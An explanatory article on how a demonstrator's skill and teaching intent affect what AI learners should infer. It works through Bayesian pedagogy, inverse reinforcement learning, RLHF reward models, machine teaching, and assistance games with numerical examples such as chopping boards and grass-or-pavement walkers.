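# How demonstrator expertise and teaching intent change what AI systems should learn

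## Task skill and teaching intent as separate properties of a demonstrator

AI systems can learn from people when engineers record how a person drives, annotators write sample answers for a chatbot, or someone marks the better of two answers. The demonstrator is the person or program whose behaviour the learner learns from. Demonstrators vary in expertise, which is how well they can do or judge the task, and in teaching intent, which is the aim of changing what the learner believes, beyond getting the task done. Both properties affect what a learner may reasonably conclude from a demonstrator's behaviour.

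*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compares cooking a chicken for dinner with teaching a complete beginner to cook one. Someone making dinner works as efficiently as possible while keeping the raw meat away from other food. This is a naturalistic demonstration, or "doing", because the behaviour is aimed only at the task. Someone teaching takes extra care over parts of the process, for instance by making sure the beginner sees them wash their hands thoroughly after touching the raw chicken. This is a pedagogical demonstration, or "showing", because the cook chose or altered the behaviour so that an observer would learn from it.

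An observer of the dinner learns that this sequence of steps ends in a cooked chicken, but can't easily tell which steps matter, because the cook may have washed their hands out of habit or because their fingers were sticky. An observer of the lesson can also reason about what the cook chose to emphasize. The cook deliberately made the washing visible, so contact between raw meat and other food is probably bad. Omissions are informative too, since a teacher who knew of another danger would presumably have pointed it out.

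Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that sharing a chopping board between chicken and salad is dangerous or harmless, and then sees a cook take out a second board. A competent cook who is only making dinner always uses a second board if sharing is dangerous, and does so half the time, for convenience, if sharing is harmless. Bayes' rule weights each possibility by how well it predicts the cook's choice, so the observer should now put the probability of danger at 1 / (1 + ½), or two thirds. A competent cook who is teaching would have deliberately used a single board if sharing were harmless, to show that it was, so the second board raises the probability of danger to one. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) works through a case of the same form, in which a person walks on grass or on pavement.

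A cook who doesn't know whether sharing a board with the chicken is dangerous might follow a rule picked by guesswork. This cook is equally likely to use a second board whether or not sharing is dangerous. The observer therefore learns only what the cook believes, and should still put the probability of danger at one half, however earnestly the cook holds up the second board.

### Four kinds of demonstrator

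Psychologists have modelled knowledge and intent as separate variables. *Epistemic trust* (Shafto, Eaves and colleagues, 2012) describes how a young child might decide whom to believe about the name of an unfamiliar object. In the model, a knowledgeable speaker always believes the correct name, while an ignorant speaker believes a name picked at random. A helpful speaker then chooses the word most likely to lead the child to share the speaker's belief, and an unhelpful speaker tries to prevent that. From the word, the child infers the object's name, the speaker's knowledge and the speaker's intent together. The model only covers speakers who help or hinder on purpose, so it would need a further case for someone who is simply getting on with a task, such as the cook making dinner.

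Skilled demonstrators who don't intend to teach are common in nature. Adult chimpanzees crack palm nuts with stone hammers while adolescents watch, and the young can take up to four years to become proficient. The adults rarely correct or encourage them, according to Gärdenfors (2017), in *Demonstration and Pantomime in the Evolution of Teaching*. The article *Social cognition* (2008) makes the same distinction for mothers and infants. A mother can display her knowledge just by doing something skilful, but when she teaches, she demonstrates it explicitly and makes sure the infant is ready to take it in.

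A program can also be a demonstrator, and the closest thing it has to teaching intent is the objective its developers trained it for. *LeAct* (2026) concerns what it calls silent experts, such as a poker program that outputs good moves without reasons, leaving a language model to reconstruct the reasoning itself. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) notes that developers usually reward a model for solving hard problems from scratch, even when its eventual job is to produce reasoning for a student model to learn from. The paper proposes training such models to explain solutions instead.

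| | Teaching | Only doing |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | Everyday: an experienced cook shows a beginner how to handle raw chicken. Machine learning: a language model that has the correct solutions writes explanations for a student model. | Everyday: the same cook makes dinner. Machine learning: a strong poker program supplies moves without reasons, as in *LeAct*. |
| Unskilled | Everyday: a novice earnestly teaches a friend to rinse raw chicken in the sink, which spreads bacteria. Machine learning: an annotator with no medical training writes careful answers to medical questions for a chatbot to copy, some of them wrong. | Everyday: the novice makes dinner and undercooks the meat. Machine learning: recorded trips by learner drivers end up in the training data for a self-driving car. |

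A learner faces the hardest choice when an unskilled teacher disagrees with a skilled demonstrator who isn't teaching. *Learning from communication versus observation in great apes* (2022) tested apes in this situation. One demonstrator addressed the ape with communicative cues but failed to activate a device. Another activated a second device without communicating. The ape then chose between the two devices.

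Skill and teaching intent both vary by degree, though the table divides them sharply. As Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) point out in *Communication in Action*, a father showing his daughter how to tie her shoes wants her to learn and also wants the shoes tied, and he has to balance the two aims when they compete. Skill can also vary within a person, as a good driver may be hopeless at parking.

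### Performing, judging and knowing what a learner lacks

The word "expertise" covers several abilities, and an expert may not have all of them. *Criteria for performance evaluation* (Weiss, Brennan and colleagues, 2009) sorts expert tasks into judgment, prediction, teaching and physical performance. It argues that judgment underlies all four, but that forecasters must also anticipate change, instructors must also communicate and motivate, and performers must also have the physical ability to carry out the plan. A golfer, for example, can read the slope of a green correctly and still miss the putt.

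Performing well means getting the task done, which an observer can often check from the result. Judging well means telling good work from bad. Where there is no agreed right answer, as with film reviews or prison sentences, Weiss and colleagues look for two signs of good judgement. An expert responds differently to different cases, and responds similarly when a similar case recurs. They regard these signs as necessary but not sufficient, since a judge can show both and still be wrong. Research on learning from human comparisons usually treats expertise as skill at judging. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) defines it as a teacher's ability to assess behaviour reliably according to the teacher's own underlying preferences.

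People disagree about whether someone can judge work without being able to do it. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the skill and tacit knowledge needed to participate fully in an activity, from interactional expertise, which American Scientist (2008) describes as being able to talk competently about an activity without being able to do it. They suggest that interactional expertise is what matters in peer review. The reviewer in Physics World's *spot the physicist* disagrees, and would rather have a paper on gravitational waves reviewed by a physicist from another field than by a sociologist who had learned to talk like a specialist. The same disagreement arises when developers ask people to compare computer programs that those people could not have written.

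Knowing what a learner lacks is a further ability, part of which the educationist Lee Shulman called pedagogical content knowledge. *Those Who Understand* (Shulman, 1986) describes this as including knowledge of the most useful examples and analogies for a topic, what makes the topic easy or difficult, and which misconceptions students bring to it. An examination of this knowledge would ask which misunderstandings of photosynthesis are most likely among preadolescents, and so could distinguish a biology teacher from a biology major. Examiners have not always emphasized this difference. California's March 1875 test for elementary school teachers gave 50 of its 1,000 points to the theory and practice of teaching.

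This knowledge is also distinct from the wish to teach. Gärdenfors lists four characteristics of a demonstration: the demonstrator actually performs the task, makes sure the learner is attending, intends the learner to perceive the right actions in the right order, and slows down or exaggerates some of them. A surgeon may intend all of this and still slow down at the wrong moment because she has forgotten which step confuses beginners. She has the skill and the intention to teach but lacks an accurate picture of the student.

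### How machines learn from demonstrators

Most of the relevant machine learning starts from a reward function, a rule that scores how good each state or action is. In an example from Ho and colleagues' *Communication in Action*, red tomatoes keep a person healthy and green ones cause sickness. A reward function might then give +1 for eating a red tomato and −1 for eating a green one.

Imitation learning trains a system to act as its demonstrators acted. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) gives the example of an expert driver who turns right at a crossroads. The system receives "turn right" as the correct answer for that situation. The approach is simple and efficient, but the demonstrators' errors also go into the data.

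Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe imitation as learning how an expert solves a task. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) addresses why the expert acts that way, by inferring from the behaviour a reward function that the demonstrator could be pursuing. Suppose the left turn at a junction is shorter but passes a school, and a driver turns right every morning. An imitator learns to turn right there, whereas an IRL system may infer a penalty for driving past schools, which it can apply in a town where the school is on the right. The inference can be wrong, because a driver who mistakenly believes that the right turn is quicker behaves the same way.

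To infer a reward from behaviour, a learner needs some assumption about how reliably people choose what is good. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose better options exponentially more often. For two options A and B with rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability of choosing A is

exp(β·r(A)) / (exp(β·r(A)) + exp(β·r(B))).

The parameter β measures reliability. With the tomatoes at +1 and −1, a person picks the red one half the time if β = 0, about 73% of the time if β = 0.5, and about 98% of the time if β = 2. Some researchers, including Ho and colleagues in *Showing versus Doing*, instead divide by a parameter λ, so a small λ means a reliable demonstrator.

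β describes accidental slips better than mistaken beliefs, though many researchers read it as a measure of expertise. A person who is convinced that green tomatoes are the healthy ones will choose green nearly every time, and no positive value of β predicts that from the true rewards. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. They argue that the standard model treats departures from good judgment as uniform random noise, when some of them are systematic.

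Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies these ideas to language models, among other systems. To build a chatbot, developers usually start by training a model to imitate replies written by annotators. For example, an annotator might write a good reply to the question "Can I put cooked chicken back on the plate that held it raw?" Annotators then compare pairs of the model's own replies and mark the better one in each pair. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, a second model that scores each reply, so that its scores predict the choices as well as possible under the Boltzmann formula. If the reward model gives one reply 2 points and the other 0.5, then with β = 1 it predicts that annotators will prefer the higher-scoring reply about 82% of the time. Finally, developers train the chatbot to produce replies that score well.

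Demonstrations leave more room for teaching than comparisons do. An annotator writing a reply can explain why to use a clean plate, much as a cook might make a show of washing to teach a learner, but an annotator comparing two finished replies can only pick one. Both formats require judgment, and writing a reply also requires the annotator to do the task.

### Two questions for the evidence

A literal learner assumes that the demonstrator is only doing the task, while a pragmatic learner assumes that the demonstrator chose the behaviour to inform it, and so draws the stronger conclusions that the cookery lesson allowed. The literal assumption is natural for a car that learns from ordinary traffic, since the drivers around it are not trying to teach. A person training a household robot, however, knows that the robot is learning and may well behave differently. In many settings, the learner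 cannot tell whether the demonstrator is teaching. In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues therefore also consider an observer who must jointly infer where someone thinks the cookies are and whether that person is trying to show where they are.

Horter and colleagues note that developers typically set β to one constant for everyone, which gives a specialist's considered comparison the same weight as a tired person's guess. Daniels-Koch and Freedman call the difficulty of weighing teachers of different skill the expertise problem. The reliability of feedback depends on who gave it and how well that person knows the relevant part of the task. The learner may have a record of which teacher answered, but it cannot observe that teacher's skill directly and must estimate it from the same data it is trying to learn from.

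The answers constrain each other. In the chopping-board case, a learner that mistook the guessing cook for a competent teacher would go from a probability of one half to certainty on uninformative evidence.

Proofs establish what follows from a model of teacher and learner, but not whether real people fit the model, which is why Milli and Dragan also tested theirs on human demonstrations. Laboratory experiments record how people actually teach and learn, though usually in small artificial tasks such as crossing a grid of coloured tiles. Studies of people teaching machines involve the relevant kind of learner, but their results are tied to the particular machine and the instructions its teachers received. Simulations let a researcher vary skill alone and know its true value, but the researcher has to specify each teacher's strengths by hand, as Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge. Data from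 language-model annotators come from the people whose judgments matter in practice, but in these data skill, motive, pay and the difficulty of the work tend to vary together.

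## The mathematics of learning from deliberately chosen examples

An observer could draw different conclusions from the second chopping board depending on how the cook had decided to use it. Bayesian models of teaching express this dependence in equations. In *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) describe a teacher who knows the right answer and picks examples to help a learner find it. The learner knows the teacher is trying to help and takes this into account.

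### The teacher's choice and the learner's inference

Call each possible answer a hypothesis, h, and the examples the data, d. The learner starts with a prior probability P(h) for each hypothesis and updates it by Bayes' rule:

P_learner(h | d) = P(d | h)·P(h) / Σ P(d | h′)·P(h′)

The sum runs over every hypothesis h′ the learner is considering. The likelihood, P(d | h), is the probability of seeing those examples if h is true. It depends on who or what produced the examples, so the learner needs some assumption about the source to calculate it.

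If the source is a teacher, the likelihood is the teacher's rule for choosing examples:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Each possible set of examples gets a score, and dividing that score by the sum of all the scores gives the probability that the teacher picks that set. The teacher is more likely to pick a set that would leave the learner more confident in the truth.

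The exponent α controls how strongly the teacher favours the best examples. Suppose two examples are consistent with the truth, but one would leave the learner 90% sure of it and the other only 30% sure. With α = 0, the teacher picks each one half the time. With α = 1, the teacher picks in proportion to the learner's resulting belief in the truth, and so chooses the better example 75% of the time. With α = 2 the figure is 90%, and as α goes to infinity it approaches 100%. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1 throughout. They prefer a teacher who sometimes picks the second-best example because real teachers can misjudge what a learner already believes, and the example that seems best to the teacher may then be a poor one.

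α is easy to confuse with β from the Boltzmann formula, but it describes how reliably someone picks informative examples. Like β, it doesn't cover ignorance, since the teacher in this model always knows which hypothesis is true.

In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho and colleagues illustrate the teacher's rule with the concept "even numbers". If someone draws three even numbers at random, replacing each before drawing the next, the sequence 2, 2, 2 is exactly as likely as 2, 18, 202, but 2, 18, 202 teaches the concept much better. Suppose the numbers go up to 202 and the learner is also considering the concept "the number 2". That concept always produces 2, 2, 2, whereas "even numbers" produces it about one time in a million, so a learner who sees 2, 2, 2 will settle on "the number 2". The sequence 2, 18, 202 rules that concept out. Even a teacher with α = 1 would therefore choose 2, 18, 202 about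 a million times as often as 2, 2, 2.

The two rules depend on each other, because the teacher chooses examples based on what the learner will infer, and a learner who knows about the teaching draws inferences based on how the teacher chooses. One way to solve the pair of equations is to start with a learner who assumes the examples are random, work out how a teacher would choose for that learner, then work out what a learner would infer from that teacher, and repeat until the numbers stop changing. Shafto and colleagues note that the equations can have several solutions, and that the starting assumption determines which one this procedure reaches. They present the solution as a description of the end result of good teaching and learning, and don't claim that people go through these steps in their heads.

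### What a missing example means

Shafto and colleagues compare teaching with two kinds of random sampling. In weak sampling, someone picks an object at random and says whether it belongs to the concept. In strong sampling, someone picks at random only from the objects that belong.

Suppose a room holds 20 objects, including two cats and three other animals. A speaker points to one of the cats and calls it a "dax". A learner thinks the word is equally likely to mean "cat" or "animal".

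- Under weak sampling, the speaker had a 1 in 20 chance of landing on that cat whatever the word means, so the odds stay even.
- Under strong sampling, the chance was 1 in 2 if "dax" means "cat" and 1 in 5 if it means "animal". The probability of "cat" rises to 5/7, or 71%.
- A teacher with α = 1 who wanted to convey "animal" would mostly avoid the cats, because a cat suggests the narrower meaning. The chance of picking that particular cat falls to 8%, while a teacher of "cat" still picks it half the time. The probability of "cat" rises to 25/29, or 86%.

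The learner has seen the same cat in each case, so the difference comes from the dog that the speaker didn't point to. Under weak sampling, the dog's absence is no evidence about the meaning, even after three cats in a row. Under strong sampling, its absence becomes stronger evidence for the narrow meaning with each example, and three cats bring the probability of that meaning to 94%. With a teacher, a single example is already strong evidence for the narrow meaning.

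Shafto, Goodman and Frank, in *Learning from others*, distinguish teaching from skilled action not meant to teach. In one of their cases, a toy has zero, one or two hidden effects, each equally probable. Tim pulls a knob, the toy squeaks, and he stops. If he pulled the knob at random, there is a 50% chance of a second effect. The same is true if he knows the toy well and loves squeaking, because he would have no reason to set off another effect. If he is teaching, he would usually have shown both effects if the toy had two. After one round of reasoning about the teacher, the probability that squeaking is the only effect is 69%, and with further rounds it approaches 100%.

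In another case, Bob presses both buttons on a box and a light comes on. If he pressed at random, the probability that the light needs both buttons is 1/3. If he knows the box and only wants light, the probability is 1/2, because he would always press both buttons if the light needed both and only sometimes if it didn't. If he is teaching, it is 2/3 after one round and eventually 1. So skilled action without teaching intent can give an observer evidence about what the task requires, as with Bob, but no evidence about possibilities that the task doesn't involve, as with Tim.

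These inferences are less reliable when the teacher is ignorant, as the guessing cook was. A teacher who has discovered only that the toy squeaks will demonstrate only the squeak, whatever else the toy does, and the learner may then stop exploring too early.

A learner can need far fewer examples when a teacher chooses them to be helpful. In a game that Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths use, a teacher thinks of a rectangle on a board and marks points as inside or outside it. A learner who sees random points needs six particular ones to be certain of the rectangle, four just outside the edges and two just inside, and these could take a long time to turn up. A teacher can convey the rectangle well with two points in opposite corners. The learner draws the tightest rectangle around them, because a teacher with a larger rectangle in mind would have put the points further apart.

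### From examples to behaviour

Ho and colleagues carried this model over to demonstrations by replacing the hypothesis with a reward function, R, and the examples with a path, j, made up of states and actions. Their model has three layers. At the bottom is a person who is only doing the task, and who follows the Boltzmann rule:

P_doing(a | s, R) ∝ exp(Q*(s, a) / λ)

Q*(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. λ stands for 1/β. The probability of a whole path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. An observer who assumes doing, which makes this observer a literal learner, works backwards from the path to the reward:

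P_observing(R | j) ∝ P_doing(j | R)·P(R)

A person who is showing then picks paths by what that observer would conclude:

P_showing(j | R) ∝ P_observing(R | j)^α

The last line is the teacher's rule applied to paths instead of examples. It favours behaviour that a person just doing the task would have no special reason to choose. Suppose a grid has one possible goal in the lower right corner and another in the upper right, and a person starts in the lower left and is heading for the upper right. Going right and then up is as short as going up and then right, but going right first also fits the lower goal, so the model favours going up first. On a grid of coloured tiles, where some colours are safe and others carry a penalty, the model predicts detours across several safe colours, and even loops back and forth over them, when a plain white path would reach the goal sooner.

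This version compares whole paths drawn from a finite list. The cost of a detour to the demonstrator enters only indirectly, through which paths make the list and what the observer infers from them. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, instead treat showing as planning over the observer's beliefs. The demonstrator keeps track of two things, the state of the world and the probability that a literal observer currently gives to each possible task. Each action changes both. The reward for a step is

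task reward + κ × (observer's new belief in the true task − observer's previous belief in it)

where κ sets how much the demonstrator cares about being understood. If a detour costs 2 points and would raise the observer's belief in the truth from 0.5 to 0.9, it is worth taking when 0.4κ exceeds 2, which means when κ is above 5. With κ = 0 the demonstrator is only doing the task. The formula can therefore describe someone with both aims, like the father tying his daughter's shoes.

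Planning over beliefs also explains why a demonstrator might repeat an action. A demonstrator who crosses the same safe tile twice is back in the same place, but the observer's beliefs have changed. The 2018 model adds a pragmatic learner, who reasons about a demonstrator who is showing the task in the same way that the literal learner reasons about one who is simply doing it. When a parent folds the laces into obvious "bunny ears", a literal learner has to explain the shape by the knot itself, while a pragmatic learner can attribute it to the teaching.

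### Grass and pavement, worked by hand

Milli and Dragan use the example of a person walking on grass or pavement. Pavement is always allowed, but grass may be either allowed or forbidden, and the learner initially considers both possibilities equally likely. A literal human uses each surface half the time if grass is allowed and keeps to the pavement if it is forbidden.

Suppose the learner sees the person take the pavement. A literal learner calculates

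P(grass allowed | pavement) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × 1) = 1/3.

If the person had walked on the grass, the answer would have been 1.

Now suppose that the person is teaching this literal learner, with α = 1, and that grass is allowed. Walking on grass would leave the learner with a belief of 1 in the truth, and taking the pavement would leave a belief of 1/3. The teacher therefore walks on grass with probability 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 3/4 and takes the pavement with probability 1/4. If grass is forbidden, the teacher always takes the pavement. A pragmatic learner who sees the pavement uses these probabilities instead:

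P(grass allowed | pavement) = (½ × ¼) / (½ × ¼ + ½ × 1) = 1/5.

How much stronger the pragmatic learner's conclusion is depends on α.

| α | How often the teacher walks on grass when it is allowed | Pragmatic learner's probability that grass is allowed, after seeing pavement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 1/5 |
| 2 | 9/10 | 1/11 |
| infinite | always | 0 |

Milli and Dragan's illustration and the teaching cook with the chopping boards both correspond to the bottom row. Further rounds of mutual reasoning have a similar effect to increasing α. If the teacher takes the pragmatic learner into account, and the learner takes that into account in turn, the probability falls from 1/5 to 1/7. The next round lowers it to 1/9, and it continues to fall towards zero with more rounds.

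The planning version of showing gives the same behaviour for a suitable κ. When grass is allowed, stepping onto it raises the literal learner's belief in the truth from 1/2 to 1, which adds κ/2 to the demonstrator's reward. Taking the pavement lowers the belief from 1/2 to 1/3, which subtracts κ/6. The grass is therefore better by 2κ/3. A demonstrator who follows the Boltzmann rule with λ = 1 walks on grass three quarters of the time when κ is about 1.65.

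A learner infers too much if it answers 1/5 when the person was only walking home, and too little if it answers 1/3 when the person was teaching. The next section covers Milli and Dragan's proof of which mistake is worse.

### Machine teaching

Bayesian models of teaching describe how a reasonable teacher might choose examples, while machine teaching studies how well the best possible teacher could do. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) defines the problem as finding the set of examples that brings a given learning algorithm close enough to a given target with the least teaching effort, usually measured by the number of examples.

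The opening case is a threshold somewhere between 0 and 1. Points below it are negative, points at or above it are positive, and the learner has to locate it to within 0.001.

- With points drawn at random, the gap around the threshold shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of points. The learner needs about 1,000 of them.
- A learner that chooses which points to ask about can halve the remaining interval each time, and needs about 10.
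- A teacher who knows the threshold needs two, one just below it and one just above.

A teacher needs only two examples to teach a threshold to any desired precision, because placing them closer together on either side of the threshold narrows the range where it could lie. The teaching dimension is the smallest number of examples that singles out the target for a learner that keeps every hypothesis consistent with what it has seen. Two examples identify a threshold exactly only when the possible thresholds form a discrete list, since on a continuous line a small gap always remains between the examples. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) makes this point before extending the idea to common statistical learners that settle on one hypothesis.

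Two examples are enough only if the teacher knows how the learner learns. Zhu and colleagues show this with a simple regression, in which a learner estimates the slope θ of a line through the origin, y = θx. If the true slope is 1, a learner that uses ordinary least squares can learn it from the single point (1, 1). Many learners instead use ridge regression, which pulls estimates towards zero to reduce overfitting. From one point (x, y), such a learner estimates the slope as xy / (x² + λ), where λ is the strength of the pull. With λ = 1, it estimates a slope of 1/2 from (1, 1). To teach it the true slope with a single point at x = 1, the teacher has to show (1, 2), which isn't on the true line.

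If the teacher has misjudged the learner and λ is really 2, the learner will infer a slope of 2/3 from the point (1, 2). If the learner knows which λ the teacher assumed, it can work out that the intended slope was 1 and replace the point with (1, 3), which gives the right answer for λ = 2. This is another form of pragmatic learning, because the learner uses the teacher's intentions to interpret the example. An example chosen very well for one learner can mislead others. A learner that took (1, 2) as a plain fact about the line would conclude that the slope is 2.

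The ideal machine teacher has subject expertise, teaching intent and perfect knowledge of what the learner lacks. Zhu and colleagues discuss what happens when the teacher knows less about the learner. A teacher who knows that the learner uses ridge regression but doesn't know λ cannot teach the slope exactly with any finite set of examples, but can probe the learner by asking for predictions. A teacher who must use the same examples for several different learners generally cannot teach them all perfectly.

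Learners that know they are being taught can manage with fewer examples, but the mathematics has to rule out cheating. If teacher and learner could agree in advance that the seventh object on a list stands for the seventh concept, and so on, one example would be enough to teach any concept, and the number of examples needed would not measure how hard the concept is. Theorists call this collusion, and Zhu and colleagues report that it has no generally accepted definition.

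### Choosing demonstrations for inverse reinforcement learning

A demonstration rules out reward functions just as a labelled point rules out thresholds. Suppose a robot is learning how much a person dislikes mud. Each dry square on a path carries a penalty of 1, and each muddy square carries an unknown penalty m. From one starting point, the person can reach home over six dry squares or two muddy ones, and takes the dry route. If the person chose well, 2m is at least 6, so m is at least 3. From another starting point, the dry route is eight squares long and the muddy route is still two. The person goes through the mud, so m is at most 4. Together, the two demonstrations bracket m, as the teacher's two points bracket the threshold. A demonstration from a start where the dry route was also two squares long would have shown only that m is at least 1.

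Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, turned this into an algorithm. They write the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as the type of ground underfoot. Each demonstrated action gives an inequality on the weights, because the chosen action must be at least as good as every alternative. The algorithm repeatedly adds the demonstration that most reduces the volume of weights still possible. In simulated navigation tasks, it picked starting points where two routes were almost equally good. A learner given demonstrations from random starting points needed, on average, 16 times as many to do about as well on two of the tasks and 8 times as many on the other two. Every demonstration in both conditions followed the optimal policy, so the difference came entirely from which demonstrations the learner saw, not from the demonstrator's skill.

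Using the volume of possible weights as the target can make the algorithm stop too early. Brown and Niekum (2018) point out in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that when a demonstrator shows two equally good actions from the same state, the resulting inequalities hold only for weights that give both actions exactly the same value. The possible weights then lie on a flat surface with no volume, so the algorithm stops even though a great many reward functions may remain.

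Brown and Niekum try to narrow the reward down to what they call the behavioural equivalence class, the set of all reward functions for which the teacher's policy is optimal. No set of demonstrations can narrow it further, since changes such as doubling every reward don't affect how anyone should act. Each boundary of the class corresponds to an inequality such as "m is at least 3", and each demonstration supplies some of these inequalities. Finding the smallest set of demonstrations that supplies them all is therefore a set cover problem, in which one tries to cover a list of items with as few sets as possible. Their algorithm removes redundant inequalities and then repeatedly picks the demonstration that supplies the most missing ones.

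On 20 random grids, the volume method at its most thorough chose about 8 state-action pairs, took almost three hours per grid, and left the learner with the wrong action in 19% of states. The set-cover method chose about 17 pairs in one second and left the learner with the wrong action in 0.7% of states. The smaller set was too small here. The set-cover method's guarantee assumes demonstrations without errors, so it doesn't cover an unskilled demonstrator.

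Brown and Niekum also built a learner that assumes its demonstrations were chosen to teach. A standard Bayesian learner scores a reward function by how well it explains the demonstrated actions. Theirs multiplies that score by exp(−λ × gap), where the gap is how much less informative the demonstrations would be than the best set of the same size if that reward function were the true one. A reward function therefore scores lower if a good teacher of it would have shown something else. λ represents confidence that the demonstrator is teaching, and setting it to 0 gives the standard learner. In a simulated task of sorting balls into bins, the new learner needed fewer demonstrations than the standard one. However, the demonstrations came from the same set-cover algorithm that the learner used to model a good teacher, so its model matched the actual teacher perfectly.

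People are also the learners in some of this research. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) uses behavioural equivalence classes to judge how well a demonstration conveys a robot's policy to a human observer, and assumes that the observer learns by IRL. How informative a demonstration is judged to be depends on that assumption, just as the point (1, 2) depended on λ.

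### The assistance game

In all of these models, the researcher assumes that the demonstrator wants to teach, either by setting κ above zero or by making the learner's success the objective. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead derives this wish from a game in which a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which represents what the human wants. The human observes θ and the robot doesn't, though both know the prior probability of each value. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game.

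The human has a reason to act informatively even though the rules don't reward teaching or learning. The robot will do better later if it knows θ, and the human benefits from what the robot does well. In an earlier model by Fern and colleagues, an assistant also infers a hidden goal, but the human is part of the environment and so does not choose whether to teach.

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth θ to a human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human makes two items while a robot watches. The robot then works alone and can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

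A human with θ = 0.49 very slightly prefers staples. Without a robot, the human would do best to make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a literal robot that sees two staples will infer only that θ is below one half. Its average estimate is 1/4, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to this human. If the robot sees one of each, it infers that the human is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. By giving up 0.02 during the demonstration, the human gains 4.1 afterwards.

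The same arithmetic gives the exact range of θ in which the human should make one of each. Making one of each leads to a total of 1 + 50 = 51, whatever θ is. Making two staples leads to 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ). One of each is therefore better than two staples when θ is above 41/92, about 0.45, and by symmetry the human should switch to two paperclips when θ is above 51/92, about 0.55. A human acting as if alone would make one of each only when θ is exactly one half. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this case to prove that expert performance of the task is not always the best demonstration, even for a robot that expects expert performance.

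The example also shows the limits of the incentive. A human with θ = 0.2 makes two staples, just as they would if acting alone, because the efficient action already gives the robot the right information. If the robot had nothing left to do after the demonstration, the human would have no reason to sacrifice even 0.02. A person who doesn't expect the machine's later behaviour to affect them, such as a driver whose trips end up in a dataset, is in much the same position.

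In a larger simulation, the robot watched a path across a grid and then had to navigate from a random position. A simulated expert went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, so the robot learned where that spot was and little else. A simulated teacher visited both rewarding areas. Over 500 random reward functions, the robot estimated the reward more accurately and performed better after watching the teacher. Teaching worked best when the robot assumed that the demonstrator was moderately reliable. A robot that assumed random behaviour learned nothing from the path, and one that assumed perfect behaviour could not distinguish between the many reward functions that led to the same path.

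These demonstrations were designed for a robot that interprets them literally. If the robot also adapts to the human, the best pair of strategies combines showing with pragmatic learning. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) introduces an exact method that needs exponentially less computation than the previous one, and uses it to solve larger games. In the solutions, the human teaches and the robot interprets the behaviour as teaching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes full planning over beliefs as still too slow for a robot to do while helping someone. *AssistanceZero* (2025) extends assistance games from the ten or so possible rewards of earlier work to about 10^400.

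Both players also have to find a best pair of strategies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe such a pair as the best the human and robot could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned θ, and they acknowledge that nobody can program the human's half. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a repeated version of the game and gives efficient algorithms with which the human and the assistant can each learn a near-optimal strategy without a central planner. The result applies only if the person adjusts their behaviour in roughly the way the human's algorithm prescribes.

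## Proofs about misreading a teacher's intent

Milli and Dragan ask whether a learner does worse when it mistakes ordinary behaviour for teaching or when it mistakes teaching for ordinary behaviour. They prove a ranking for every game in which the human and the learner share a payoff, including the assistance game, and take it as a reason to prefer literal learners. Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fisac question that advice in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*.

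### The ranking and its proof

Let U(H, R) be the average payoff when a human of type H is paired with a learner of type R. The payoff can be the reward a robot goes on to earn, or the accuracy of its beliefs about what the human wants. There are two types of each:

- H0 is a person who is only doing the task.
- R0 is a literal learner. No other learner gets a higher payoff with H0.
- H1 is a person who is teaching. R0 does at least as well with H1 as with H0.
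- R1 is a pragmatic learner. No other learner gets a higher payoff with H1.

The theorem is

U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1).

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

1. R1 is the best possible learner for H1, so U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0).
2. Teaching doesn't make things worse for the literal learner, so U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0).
3. R0 is the best possible learner for H0, so U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1).

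A literal learner with a teaching human does at least as well as a pragmatic learner with a literal human. The proof requires the learner to respond perfectly to the kind of person it expects, but the teaching human only has to do no worse with a literal learner than a literal human would. The same argument works for any two neighbouring levels of mutual reasoning, so it also covers a learner that expects one more layer of reasoning than the human uses.

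The walker on grass or pavement provides a numerical check. Suppose the shared payoff is the natural logarithm of the probability that the learner gives to the truth, so that 0 is perfect and lower numbers are worse. As before, a learner that sees the person take the pavement puts the probability that grass is allowed at 1/3 if it is literal, and at 1/5 if it is pragmatic and expects a teacher with α = 1. The average scores are:

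| | Pragmatic learner | Literal learner |
|---|---|---|
| Human is teaching | −0.313 | −0.340 |
| Human is only walking | −0.514 | −0.477 |

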